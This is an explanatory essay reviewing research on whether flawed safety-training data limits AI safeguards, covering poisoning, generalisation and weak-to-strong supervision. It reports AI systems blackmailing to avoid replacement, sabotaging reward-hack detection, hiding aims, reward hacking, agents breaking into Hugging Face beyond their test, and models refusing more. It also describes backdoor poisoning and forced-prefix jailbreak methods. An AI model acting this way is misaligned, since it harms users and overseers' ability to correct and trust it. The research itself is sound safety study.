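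Shi and colleagues filtered more selectively, removing the pairs that contributed least to safety or worked against it. Removing 4 percent of the dataset raised the safety score of their 1B model from 92.3 to 94.2 and that of their 3B model from 94.9 to 96.5. Removing more did not improve either score further, and they think it started to discard rare but informative cases near the boundary between safe and unsafe.

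### 250 documents

In the experiments described so far, the wrong labels competed with correct ones. Training data can also contain a pattern that appears only in the faulty examples, so no correct examples outweigh it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* using backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger phrase.

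Researchers pretrained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through the training data. The documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers also varied the amount of clean data and trained three models for each setting, for a total of 72 models.

The backdoor didn't work with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 were enough in models of every size, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text. Without the trigger, the models wrote normally.

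Earlier work had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison. In these experiments, the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their percentage. The formula for label errors may explain this, because the error rate among texts that contain the trigger is effectively 100 percent, however much clean text the training data contains. More clean data would help only if some of it showed the right behaviour after the trigger, and nobody adds such examples for a phrase they don't know about.

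Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they used poisoned data to train a model to answer harmful requests, which is more dangerous than producing gibberish. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on a mixture of harmless conversations, harmful requests paired with refusals, and harmful requests that contained a trigger and were paired with harmful answers. How often the trigger worked depended largely on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. The model still refused harmful requests without the trigger, so an ordinary safety test would have missed the problem.

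The figure of 250 may not generalise beyond the study's conditions. Anthropic describes the behaviours studied as low-stakes and says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. Earlier researchers had found it harder to plant backdoors that bypass safeguards than ones that produce gibberish. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether backdoors from pretraining survive the safety training commercial models receive. In a separate experiment, in which a trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean data slowly weakened the effect.

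A poisoned document differs from an honest mistake because somebody designed it to be learned. But a model could learn a pattern of accidental errors in a similar way if the errors shared a cue that the rest of the data never contradicted. For example, one vendor might mislabel every request in a format that no other vendor supplies. A developer who looked only at percentages could easily dismiss a few hundred such examples in a dataset of millions.

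### Narrow faults with wide effects

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, found that a narrow fault in training data can change a model's behaviour on subjects the data never mention, even without the trigger that a backdoor needs. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant supplied code with security holes and didn't tell the user. On a selected set of open questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

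In another version of the study's dataset, the assistant wrote the same insecure code, but the user had requested it for a computer security class. Training on this version produced almost no misalignment. The code was equally flawed in both datasets, so the flaws alone can't explain the misalignment produced by the first. A plausible explanation is that the first dataset shows an assistant harming people who trust it, and the model learned to be that sort of assistant in general.

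An auditor checking individual labels would have trouble predicting this. They might find 6,000 answers containing bad code and expect the model to write bad code. But what the model learned depended on what each answer implied about the assistant, which is closer to the quality of reasoning in the data than to the correctness of labels. The same tendency can also help developers. Kutasov and colleagues relied on something like it when they used advice about other people's dilemmas to stop Claude from blackmailing anyone.

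Every example in the study's harmful fine-tuning set had the same fault, so the study doesn't show that a few bad examples will corrupt a large safety dataset. When the researchers used only 500 distinct examples, the model ended up much less misaligned. This case is closer to errors concentrated in a tenth of the data than to scattered errors, except that the damage spread beyond the part of the data that contained the errors.

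Reward hacking can produce such a fault without anyone writing a bad example. It occurs when a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in how developers measure success. For instance, if RL rewards a model for passing tests, the model may find a way to end the program early so that the tests count as passed. The reward then follows the developer's rule but no longer measures what the developer wanted.

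RL is particularly bad at averaging out errors of this kind because the model produces the responses it is trained on. Suppose a model initially exploits a flaw in the scoring once in 1,000 attempts, and that the exploit receives a reward of 1 while honest attempts receive 0.5 on average. In the idealised form of RL that Shapira and colleagues analyse, the exploit would account for 13 percent of responses at a training strength of $\beta = 10$ and 96 percent at $\beta = 20$. A scoring error that affected 0.1 percent of responses at the start would affect nearly all of them by the end, whereas in a fixed dataset it would remain rare.

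MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, studied what else a model learns when this happens. They gave a pretrained model documents about reward hacks, then trained it with RL on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training that they knew could be hacked. The model learned to cheat on the tasks, as expected. At about the same point in training, it also began to behave worse in unrelated tests, cooperating with malicious users and reasoning about hiding its aims from its developers. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 percent of cases.

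Preventing the hacks would remove the cause, but developers can't be sure of finding every flaw in their tests. The researchers found another remedy, which they call inoculation prompting. During training, they told the model that exploiting the tests was acceptable in this setting. The model still exploited them almost every time, but its misalignment on the other tests fell by 75 to 90 percent. As in Betley and colleagues' comparison, the faulty behaviour in training stayed the same, but a sentence of context changed how the model generalised from it.

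Inoculation prompting doesn't stop the cheating, and developers can only write the prompt if they suspect that a task can be exploited. MacDiarmid and colleagues made hacking more likely by supplying the documents and choosing vulnerable tasks, so we can't infer from the study how often ordinary training would have the same effect. Their results still weaken the idea that developers can always treat a faulty reward as a local problem.

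### An experiment at full scale

Averaging works when errors are scattered and correct labels outnumber them on every kind of request the model can recognise. It fails when errors share a recognisable cue or when RL can exploit them, and it may be irrelevant when the faulty examples suggest a general character. Nobody has published a test of which case applies to a leading developer's safety data. Most of the noise experiments used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Pan and colleagues used models of up to 72 billion, but trained only a small network on top of them.

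Before training a model, a developer could have several experts independently relabel a sample of the safety data, then calculate the error rate for each kind of request, source and annotator. A dataset with 10 percent errors overall and no group above 15 percent would be much less worrying than one with 3 percent overall and a few groups above 50 percent. The experts would have to come from outside the original labelling process, or they might repeat its mistakes.

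The training experiment would start from the part of the data that the experts had checked. The developer would train copies of one large model on it, adding the same number of wrong labels for each copy but distributing those labels differently. One copy would get errors at random, and another would get them all on a single kind of request. A third would get errors in the pattern that the relabelling had found among the developer's own annotators and AI judges. Every copy would need the full training process, including RL, and the developer would have to repeat each condition several times to rule out chance. The tests should cover the affected requests, similar requests with correct labels, and unrelated tasks in which the model acts on its own.

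If the copy with realistic errors behaved like the one with random errors, developers could stop worrying about most individual labels, and the claim that flawed data limits how reliable safeguards can be would be much weaker. If it behaved like the copy with concentrated errors, a low overall error rate would offer little reassurance. The developer could then repeat the experiment with ten times as much clean data and the same number of wrong labels. If the damage stayed the same, as it did with the poisoned documents, developers would have to find the errors rather than just collect more data.

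## Does safety training carry over to situations the data left out?

Even a correctly labeled safety dataset leaves out most of the situations a deployed model will face. Suppose a developer distinguishes 100 kinds of harm, 50 settings, 20 tools and 10 ways to disguise a request. That gives a million combinations, so 10,000 examples can cover at most 1 percent of them, and attackers will invent more. The safeguard's reliability therefore depends largely on what the model does when its training data contains no similar example.

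Training examples alone can't settle whether safety training will carry over, because different rules can fit all of them. A model that refuses to help hack a neighbour's wifi might be reacting to the word "hack", copying how it expects an AI to talk, or acting out of a general respect for other people's property. All three produce the same refusals on the training data, but they can lead to different behaviour when an agent on a laptop has only a neighbour's network in range. Nothing in the wording of the request signals a problem, and the fictional AIs in the model's pretraining text may have done whatever the plot required. Only the general respect for property would reliably keep the agent off the network.

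### The first few words

Early evidence suggested that safety training was superficial. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared chat models with the base models they came from and found that, on harmful requests, safety training had mainly changed the first few words of the response. Even a base model usually kept refusing if its response began with a refusal. If an attacker forced the response to begin with "Sure, here is", a chat model often gave the harmful answer.

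A gap in the training data explains this well. Safety examples nearly always open with the refusal, so they don't teach a model to stop once it has begun a harmful response. Qi and colleagues added examples in which a response begins harmfully and then switches to a refusal, and this made the attack less effective.

Kaifeng Lyu, one of those researchers, later helped apply the idea to pretraining. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) split pretraining text into short segments and used a small classifier to add a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" after each one. They followed each unsafe verdict with a marker that ends the text, so that the model could learn to check its writing as it went and stop if the text turned harmful. They tested this on models with 1.7 billion parameters. Attackers succeeded less often than against a model with ordinary safety training, whether they forced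 the opening words, optimised the prompt or fine-tuned the model. Both models refused almost every direct harmful request, so a standard safety test would not have shown the difference.

The opening words are only one surface feature. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Routine Compliance*, analyse when a safeguard should survive a change in how someone words a request. They treat the model's internal representation of a prompt as the sum of two parts, one for what the prompt asks and one for how it is worded. A disguise changes only the second part. Under some simplifying assumptions, the average shift in the representation has an upper limit:

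$$\text{shift} \le \rho\,(a\cos\alpha + L\sin\alpha)$$

Here $\rho$ is the size of the change in wording, and $\alpha$ is the angle between that change and the kinds of variation in the training data. The term $a$ shrinks as the model gets better at recovering the meaning of its training examples, while $L$ is the model's sensitivity to kinds of variation absent from that data. If a new disguise resembles the old ones, $\alpha$ is close to zero and good training keeps the shift small. If the disguise is entirely new, $\alpha$ is 90 degrees and only $L$ matters, and better performance on the training data may not reduce $L$.

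Wang and colleagues gave models practice with misleading wording by training them on 72,000 trick questions, such as whether deleting every wrong answer makes your homework completely correct. Fewer than 1 percent of the questions were about safety. The table shows how often one seven-billion-parameter model gave answers that an AI judge considered unsafe or controversial.

| Training added | Strata-Sword | WildJailbreak | SafeDialBench |
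|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 83% | 56% |
| Trick questions | 50.0% | 72% | 55% |
| Safety examples | 37.8% | 83% | 52% |
| Both | 25.2% | 73% | 46% |

The safety examples were 5,000 undisguised requests, half of them harmful and half sensitive but harmless. Training on them helped with the disguised requests in Strata-Sword but not with those in WildJailbreak. Training on the trick questions helped with both, though adding them to a stronger safety method lowered the average success rate of attacks only from 17.40 to 15.05 percent. Wang and colleagues didn't measure $\alpha$ or $L$ in these experiments, so the formula is a possible explanation of the results rather than a prediction of them.

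A model can also learn an unwanted pattern from examples that are each reasonable on their own. A team at Google DeepMind wanted Gemini 3 Flash to ask for clarification when a request was ambiguous, so they trained it on examples of this. The model then asked for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?". Reviewing the examples one at a time would not have revealed the problem. The team now has a language model search batches of training data for patterns that recur too often.

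### What models have read about AI

Where safety training gives no guidance, a model may act as its pretraining text leads it to expect an AI to act. Anthropic suspected this had happened when Claude 4, whose safety data consisted mostly of chats, blackmailed people in agentic tests. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested the idea by comparing four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each pretrained on about 550 billion tokens. The first learned from ordinary text, and the second from the same text with most documents about AI removed. The third learned from the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which AIs in high-stakes situations chose to behave well. The fourth was trained the same way, except that the AIs in its synthetic documents chose to behave badly.

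The researchers then gave the models 4,174 dilemmas, each with two options. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or, secretly, to the model's own values. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the dilemmas. The other dilemmas came from a textbook, and the researchers generated no documents for them.

| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, covered questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
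|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most documents about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The documents about well-behaved AIs helped just as much on the questions they didn't cover. It is less clear that stories about bad AIs do harm. A model that guessed would choose the misaligned option half the time, so rates of 45 and 51 percent are hard to distinguish from guessing. Adding bad examples also made no difference to the textbook questions. The improvement after filtering is better evidence of harm, although it was much smaller than the improvement from adding good examples.

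All four models then went through the same SFT and DPO. With a system prompt that asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs made the misaligned choice 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text. Even the model trained on text about badly behaved AIs did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to correct in later training.

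These models were too weak to act as agents and didn't go through RL. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), OpenAI tested the same documents on a model about the size of o4-mini. During midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, one copy of the model was given 340 million tokens about well-behaved AIs and another the same amount about badly behaved ones. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then went through SFT and RL on mathematics, coding and reasoning. OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents.

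On the two-option questions, the three copies ranked in the expected order, though the differences were smaller than Tice and colleagues found. In most chat tests, it hardly mattered whether the AIs in the documents had behaved well or badly, and both midtrained copies did at least as well as the one without documents. The copy that had read about badly behaved AIs scored higher on a benchmark of concern for human wellbeing, while the copy that had read about well-behaved AIs did better on a blackmail test. When the models acted as agents, their average scores didn't differ significantly.

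OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document may have helped by making alignment a more prominent topic for the model. If so, the documents helped in the chat tests because of their subject, and the example set by the AIs in them had little effect. But 340 million tokens may have been too few, and documents added earlier in pretraining might have had a more lasting effect. Even ordinary fine-tuning can erode what a model learns this way. In *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026), synthetic documents taught a model compassion for animals, but its advantage disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction training.

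### Cheese and reasons

Midtraining has worked better when the documents explain the behaviour that later examples demonstrate. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) wrote two specifications for an imaginary assistant with certain tastes in cheese. One attributed the tastes to a preference for affordable things, and the other to a fondness for American culture. The researchers trained one copy of Llama 3.1-8B on synthetic documents based on each specification, then fine-tuned both copies on the same chats, in which the assistant prefers, for example, cream cheese to Brie.

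The first copy favoured affordable options in art, transport and fashion. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The chats were consistent with both values, so the difference must have come from the documents. A developer could therefore check every label in a fine-tuning dataset and still not know what a model will learn from it.

Li, Wichers and colleagues then tried the method on agentic misalignment. They wrote a specification that gives reasons against putting self-preservation above all else, trained two Qwen models on documents about it, and fine-tuned them on single-exchange chats. In the test, which resembled Anthropic's blackmail scenario, an email agent could avoid replacement by doing harm. Training on both the documents and the chats lowered the rate of harmful actions from 68 to 5 percent in one model and from 54 to 7 percent in the other.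 When the models were instead fine-tuned without the documents, on chats that included the model's reasoning, the rates were 48 and 14 percent.

Safety training on chats can therefore carry over to agents, at least in this test. The documents helped most when fine-tuning data were scarce. With 41 million tokens of documents, the models needed 10 to 60 times fewer fine-tuning examples for the same result. But with enough examples that included reasoning, one of the models did about as well without the documents, so Li, Wichers and colleagues think the benefit may not last through heavy reasoning training.

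That caution may help explain OpenAI's weak results, since its models had been through that kind of training. They also weren't trained on safety examples after the documents. In the Qwen experiments, the documents were much less effective without the chats, so the two studies may not conflict.

The choice of specification also mattered. Li, Wichers and colleagues expanded a set of five rules in two ways, by explaining the values behind each rule or by adding detailed subrules to cover more cases. Both versions reduced misalignment, but the explanations did more to stop models from twisting their own safety rules to justify harm. One model did this 20 percent of the time with the original five rules, 12 percent with the subrules and 2 percent with the explanations. This is some evidence that good reasoning in the data can partly make up for poor coverage.

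Google DeepMind's results with Gemini 3 Flash were similar but less clear-cut. The team fine-tuned the model on single exchanges in which it gave difficult advice, then tested it in four very different settings, including long conversations with a delusional user and tasks in which an agent could break rules to perform better. Fine-tuning improved the results in all four. Midtraining on documents improved most of them, but only after weeks of failed attempts that often damaged the model's other abilities. Early versions could list the desired traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation.

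### From health advice to coding tests

The most extensive evidence for a general character comes from OpenAI. According to a summary by Jagadeesh and colleagues, the company had noticed that models trained on a lot of health data did especially well on held-out tests of alignment. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether rewarding good behaviour in one field could improve behaviour in others. Such an improvement would be the reverse of emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow fault makes a model behave badly in general.

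The researchers chose 15 traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm. A language model wrote realistic conversations that tested these traits in 12 fields, such as health, law and engineering. One might involve a patient coming off medication, and another a risky firmware update. Each conversation came with criteria for grading the response. The researchers replaced 5 percent of a standard RL mix with these conversations and compared the resulting model with a baseline trained only on the standard mix. Both models had the same starting point and used the same amount of computation.

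On new conversations of the same kind, the average score rose from 0.406 to 0.607. The trained model also beat the baseline on 44 of 53 independently built evaluations, which covered deception, reward hacking, health and other subjects. The average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of tests, 30 gains and 3 losses were statistically significant. The model didn't get worse at science, mathematics or programming.

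In a more demanding experiment, the 5 percent contained only conversations about health. This model beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health, by 11.3 points on average. Fourteen gains and one loss were significant. The table shows four of the results; higher scores mean better behaviour.

| Evaluation | Baseline | Health conversations added |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about the model's goals and values | 0.940 | 0.983 |
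| General misalignment | 0.840 | 0.877 |
| Avoiding deception in its reasoning | 0.595 | 0.663 |
| Avoiding reward hacking on impossible coding tasks | 0.136 | 0.400 |

The difference on general misalignment could easily be due to chance. The coding result is the most surprising, because rewarding good answers to patients made the model cheat less on programming tests that it could pass only by cheating. But a score of 0.400 is still poor, and a developer who wanted to stop the cheating would surely need to train against it directly.

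Jagadeesh and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, removing all the health and science conversations from the training data. The model still made similar gains on health evaluations, including some that used criteria written by doctors. The missing coverage didn't seem to matter much, at least for these subjects.

The researchers tested whether the gains came from the conversations or the rewards by reusing the conversations from all 12 fields but rewarding the model for general helpfulness and following instructions. This produced no significant gain on any of 10 representative evaluations, while rewarding the beneficial traits produced significant gains on seven. Because the prompts were identical, the difference came from the reward. For data quality, measuring the intended traits mattered more here than covering the right situations.

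Some of the improvement came from refusing more often. The model trained on all 12 fields refused 23.9 percent of requests in the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2 percent for the baseline, and its refusal rate in everyday chats rose from 1.5 to 2.7 percent. Jagadeesh and colleagues argue that this doesn't explain the gains. When they compared only cases in which neither model refused, the trained model did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, by 0.110 on average.

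However, seven of those 20 evaluations measured the traits the model had been trained on. The reported figures imply an average gain of only about 0.06 on the other 13. The gain disappears on two of the most important, where the scores were 0.549 and 0.551 for avoiding scheming, and 0.613 and 0.610 for avoiding deception in reasoning. The trained model probably did better overall on these two tests mainly because it refused more often.

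Even with the refusals, misbehaviour remained common. Its rate fell from 68.0 to 39.4 percent in scenarios designed to test for scheming, and from 91.3 to 67.8 percent in tests of deceptive tool use. The conversations hadn't explicitly trained good behaviour with tools, so the improvement there is evidence of transfer, but developers couldn't rely on a safeguard that fails two thirds of the time.

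The model with beneficial-trait training was also harder to corrupt. A prompt that told it to give bad medical advice lowered its average score on health evaluations from 0.455 to about 0.336, while the baseline's score fell from 0.395 to 0.144. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, the beneficial-trait model's score for general misalignment fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model that hadn't been through any RL. The protection may therefore have come from RL in general.

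### How far is "outside the training data"?

Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluations may be closer to the training data than they look, because a model's truthfulness about a diagnosis and its honesty about a failed coding task could depend on the same tendency. They regard this as part of their hypothesis that, if a few broad traits control many kinds of behaviour, developers can train those traits in some situations and expect improvement in others.

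Their own data give this idea only modest support. They compared the scores of 13 OpenAI models on 33 alignment evaluations. If one broad trait controlled everything, a model that did well on one evaluation should usually have done well on the rest. The average correlation between evaluations was 0.107, more than chance would produce but very weak. The trained model also improved less on realistic material, gaining an average of 3.6 points on 16 evaluations that used data from real users, compared with 9.1 points over the full set.

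It is also hard to predict which behaviours will change together. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution and fine-tuned separate copies of four models on individual values. They measured how each copy treated the other values when two conflicted, and scored each value that training hadn't targeted by the share of the possible improvement the model achieved. A model that acted on such a value 60 percent of the time before training and 80 percent afterwards would score 0.5, because it closed half the gap to 100 percent.

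Similarity between the written descriptions of two values barely predicted whether training on one would affect the other (correlation 0.05). Comparing the model's internal activity as it applied the values worked better (correlation 0.45), but still left much unexplained. Developers who choose training examples by reading a list of desirable traits could therefore get unexpected side effects. Liu and colleagues cite work by Ibrahim and colleagues in which training models to be more empathetic made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories.

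### Removing dangerous knowledge

If developers can't be sure how a model will behave in a new situation, they can try to limit the harm it can do. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about dangerous biology from pretraining data and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. The models knew much less about the subject, with no measured loss of unrelated abilities. They also resisted efforts to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text, far more than safeguards added after pretraining could withstand.

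Filtering dangerous knowledge out of training data doesn't depend on the model recognising a harmful request, so disguising the request in a new way can't defeat it. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information that appeared in the prompt, for example through a search tool. Agents often have such tools, so filtering protects least in agent deployments, which ordinary safety data also cover worst. Filtering also works only for knowledge that a developer can identify and do without. It is unlikely to prevent blackmail, for example, which requires little more than the ability to read and write emails.

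Filtering may fail even without a search tool if the model can work out what the developer removed. Li, Tang and colleagues studied this in an artificial medical world where drugs, alone or in pairs, lead to good or bad outcomes. They counted it as safe to state that drug B leads to heart failure, because patients need to know about side effects, but harmful to name drug B when asked how to cause heart failure. They pretrained small models on different versions of the text, then taught them to refuse harmful questions.

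Removing only the harmful statements wasn't enough, because the models could reverse the safe ones. Attackers obtained harmful answers 30.6 percent of the time by forcing the answer's opening words, and 43.2 percent of the time after fine-tuning the models on harmless data. Removing every statement about a bad outcome cut both rates to nearly zero, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73.5 to 53.9 percent. The method that inserts safety verdicts into the text did better overall, with attack rates of 7.6 and 2.2 percent and an accuracy of 75.0 percent.

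Real medical knowledge is much less tidy, and these models had only 135 million parameters. More capable models would presumably be better at inferring what a filter had removed, which would make it harder to choose between safety and usefulness.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) attributes the attack to its agents. METR, which evaluates AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* the same month. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand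 how the test's scorer worked and were less interested in stealing the answers.

The incident is weak evidence about data quality. A gap in coverage may have contributed, since few safety datasets are likely to show hundreds of agents cooperating on an attack. But METR's conclusion is about what the agents were trying to achieve, and it doesn't establish what their safety data contained or that different data would have stopped them. Training that rewarded high scores could have produced the agents' interest in the scorer, and they could reach an outside company only because technical controls had also failed.

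Studies of whether safety training transfers to new situations have mostly examined one model at a time, in a conversation or a short simulated task. Developers can't use good results from these tests to predict how a model will behave when hundreds of copies share plans and can affect real systems.

### Leaving situations out on purpose

Developers could measure transfer directly by removing a whole category of situations from the safety data, such as all tasks with tools or all contact with other agents. They would train one copy of a model on the full dataset, another on the dataset without that category, and a third on no safety data at all. Extra examples from the other categories would keep the two safety datasets the same size. If $f$ is the rate of harmful behaviour in tests of the missing category, then

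$$T = \frac{f_{\text{none}} - f_{\text{left out}}}{f_{\text{none}} - f_{\text{full}}}$$

gives the share of the benefit that carried over. Suppose the model misbehaves 40 percent of the time without safety training, 4 percent with the full dataset and 10 percent with the category left out. Then $T$ is 30/36, or about 0.83. A value near 1 would mean that the model hardly needed examples of that category, while a value near 0 would mean that training on other situations hadn't helped.

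Jagadeesh and colleagues came close to this by leaving out two subjects, health and science. A more important test would leave out kinds of action, such as using tools, working for days without supervision or coordinating with other agents. People outside the training team should write the test situations after the developer has fixed the dataset, so that nobody can adjust the data to suit them. The tests should also include harmless tasks, because without them safety training would appear to carry over perfectly in a model that refused everything. Each copy should go through the full RL used for a released model, because the benefits of midtraining seemed to fade during RL.

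This would be expensive. Even the 6.9-billion-parameter models that Tice and colleagues pretrained took about 20,000 hours of chip time each. A developer could save money by starting every copy from the same pretrained model and changing only the later training stages, but that wouldn't test the effects of pretraining data.

If $T$ stayed high for every kind of action, developers could spend less effort on listing situations and more on the reasons and rewards in their data. If $T$ were high for new subjects but low for new kinds of action, they would need safety data for each new ability before release. The lowest value of $T$ would matter more than the average, because a safeguard that carries over to nine settings can still fail badly in a tenth.

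## Can a model learn better behaviour than its weaker supervisor can teach?

Safety training can carry over to situations that nobody labelled. Situations that people labelled badly because they couldn't judge them are harder, and these will be more common if AI systems become more capable than their overseers. A model that only reproduces the judgements in its labels can't be safer than the people who wrote them, but a model might instead work out what the labels were meant to capture and do better than its supervisor. Researchers call this weak-to-strong generalisation.

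Nobody can test this on superhuman systems yet, so in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) used a small model in place of the human overseer and a large model in place of the superhuman system. They trained the small model, the supervisor, on correct labels for a task and had it label new examples. They then trained the large model, the student, on the supervisor's labels, mistakes included. They also trained another copy of the large model on correct labels to measure the ceiling, which is how well the large model can perform with good data.

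The main measure is the performance gap recovered:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor is right 70 percent of the time, the student 80 percent and the ceiling 90 percent, the student has recovered 10 of a possible 20 points, for a score of one half. A student that matches its supervisor scores zero, and one that does worse gets a negative score.

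A student can recover most of the gap between its supervisor and the ceiling and still make many errors. If the supervisor is 60 percent accurate and the ceiling is 95 percent, a student that recovers 80 percent of the gap is wrong 12 percent of the time. That error rate might be fine for sorting film reviews but not for screening weapons requests.

### Teaching GPT-4 with a much smaller model

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which was pretrained with about ten million times as much computation as the smallest. They tested the models on three kinds of task: 22 language benchmarks on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment; chess puzzles, in which the model had to find the best move; and predicting which of two responses people preferred, using the data used to train ChatGPT's reward models.

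| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary fine-tuning | With improved methods |
|---|---|---|
| Language benchmarks | More than 20%, often above 50% for the largest students | Nearly 80% for the smallest supervisor and largest student |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero for the smallest supervisors, above 40% for some small gaps | Better when intermediate models pass the labels on |
| ChatGPT preferences | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% | About 30 to 40%, partly by using correct labels to decide when to stop training |

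In nearly every setting, the student was more accurate than the model that labelled its data. This is evidence against the claim that no safeguard can be better than its data, at least as a general law about learning. It is better evidence than the noise experiments on reward models because here the researchers could compare the supervisor and the student on the same test.

The third row is the weakest, and it matters most for safeguards because developers use preference data to teach a model what to refuse. Burns and colleagues concluded that training on human preferences would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

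These results are almost three years old. The 10 percent figure describes simple fine-tuning of models from 2023, not the limit of current methods. Since then, researchers have worked out mathematically when the student should beat its supervisor and found several conditions under which it doesn't.

### Learning the concept or copying the mistakes

Like the reporter in the SmartVault, the student can either apply a concept it already has or predict what its supervisor would say. Predicting the supervisor also fits the mistaken labels, so with unlimited data the student should end up copying its supervisor. Burns and colleagues saw signs of this. When the gap between the models was large, the student's true accuracy often rose early in training and then fell before it had seen every example once. The student also agreed with the supervisor more often than the supervisor was right, so it must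 have copied some of the mistakes.

But the largest students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones did, despite having more capacity to do so. A small model's errors seem hard for a large model to reproduce, while the intended concept is already available to it. Burns and colleagues used this by adding a term to the training objective that rewards the student for confident predictions, even when they contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median recovery on the language benchmarks from about 25 to nearly 80 percent. It helped less, or did harm, when the two models were close in size.

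Training on weak labels can also improve a model's internal representations more than its answers show. Burns and colleagues trained a simple classifier to read the correct answer from the large model's internal activity. The classifier averaged 72 percent accuracy before the model was trained on weak labels and 78 percent afterwards. Fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82 percent. A developer with some correct labels might therefore get better results by training the model on weak labels first.

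### A guarantee and its conditions

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that under certain conditions the student must do at least as well as its supervisor. They considered tasks where the model predicts a number, and measured error as the average squared difference from the correct value. Their result is

$$\text{student's error} \le \text{supervisor's error} - \text{disagreement}$$

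where the disagreement is the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the supervisor's. If the supervisor's error is 0.30 and the disagreement after training is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20.

The proof treats each possible set of predictions as a point, with the squared distance between two points measuring the error or disagreement between them. The student can reach only some of these points, and training takes it to the reachable point nearest the supervisor. The proof assumes that the correct predictions are also reachable, and that a straight line between any two reachable points stays within the reachable region. The lines from the student's point to the supervisor and to the correct predictions then meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras' theorem, the supervisor's error is therefore at least the student's error plus the disagreement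 between student and supervisor. In the example, the supervisor's error is 0.30 and the disagreement is 0.10, so the student's error is at most 0.20.

The requirement about straight lines holds if training adjusts only the network's last layer, but may not hold if training changes the whole model. The proof also assumes unlimited weak labels and a student that finds the best possible fit to them. Charikar and colleagues relax some of these assumptions, but doing so adds error terms. If the student can only get close to the correct predictions, the extra term grows with the square root of the shortfall. A shortfall of 0.01 could therefore add an error on the order of 0.1, which would cancel the whole improvement in the example. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends the guarantee to other measures of error, including the one developers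 normally use to train classifiers.

The theorem guarantees that the student improves on its supervisor by as much as the two disagree, so the student improves only on the mistakes it can't reproduce. This could be a problem for very capable systems, because a student that could imitate its supervisor perfectly would make all the same errors. Greater ability helps when it lets the student learn the right answer, but it does harm if it also makes the supervisor's mistakes easy to copy.

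Pretraining usually gives a model a starting point from which it can learn the right answer. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), Yao, Wang and colleagues analysed a simplified network that had to learn a difficult concept. Starting from random settings, the network failed even with correct labels, and so did worse than a weak supervisor. It could surpass its supervisor when pretraining had already brought it close to the concept, though the supervisor's bias eventually stopped it from improving further.

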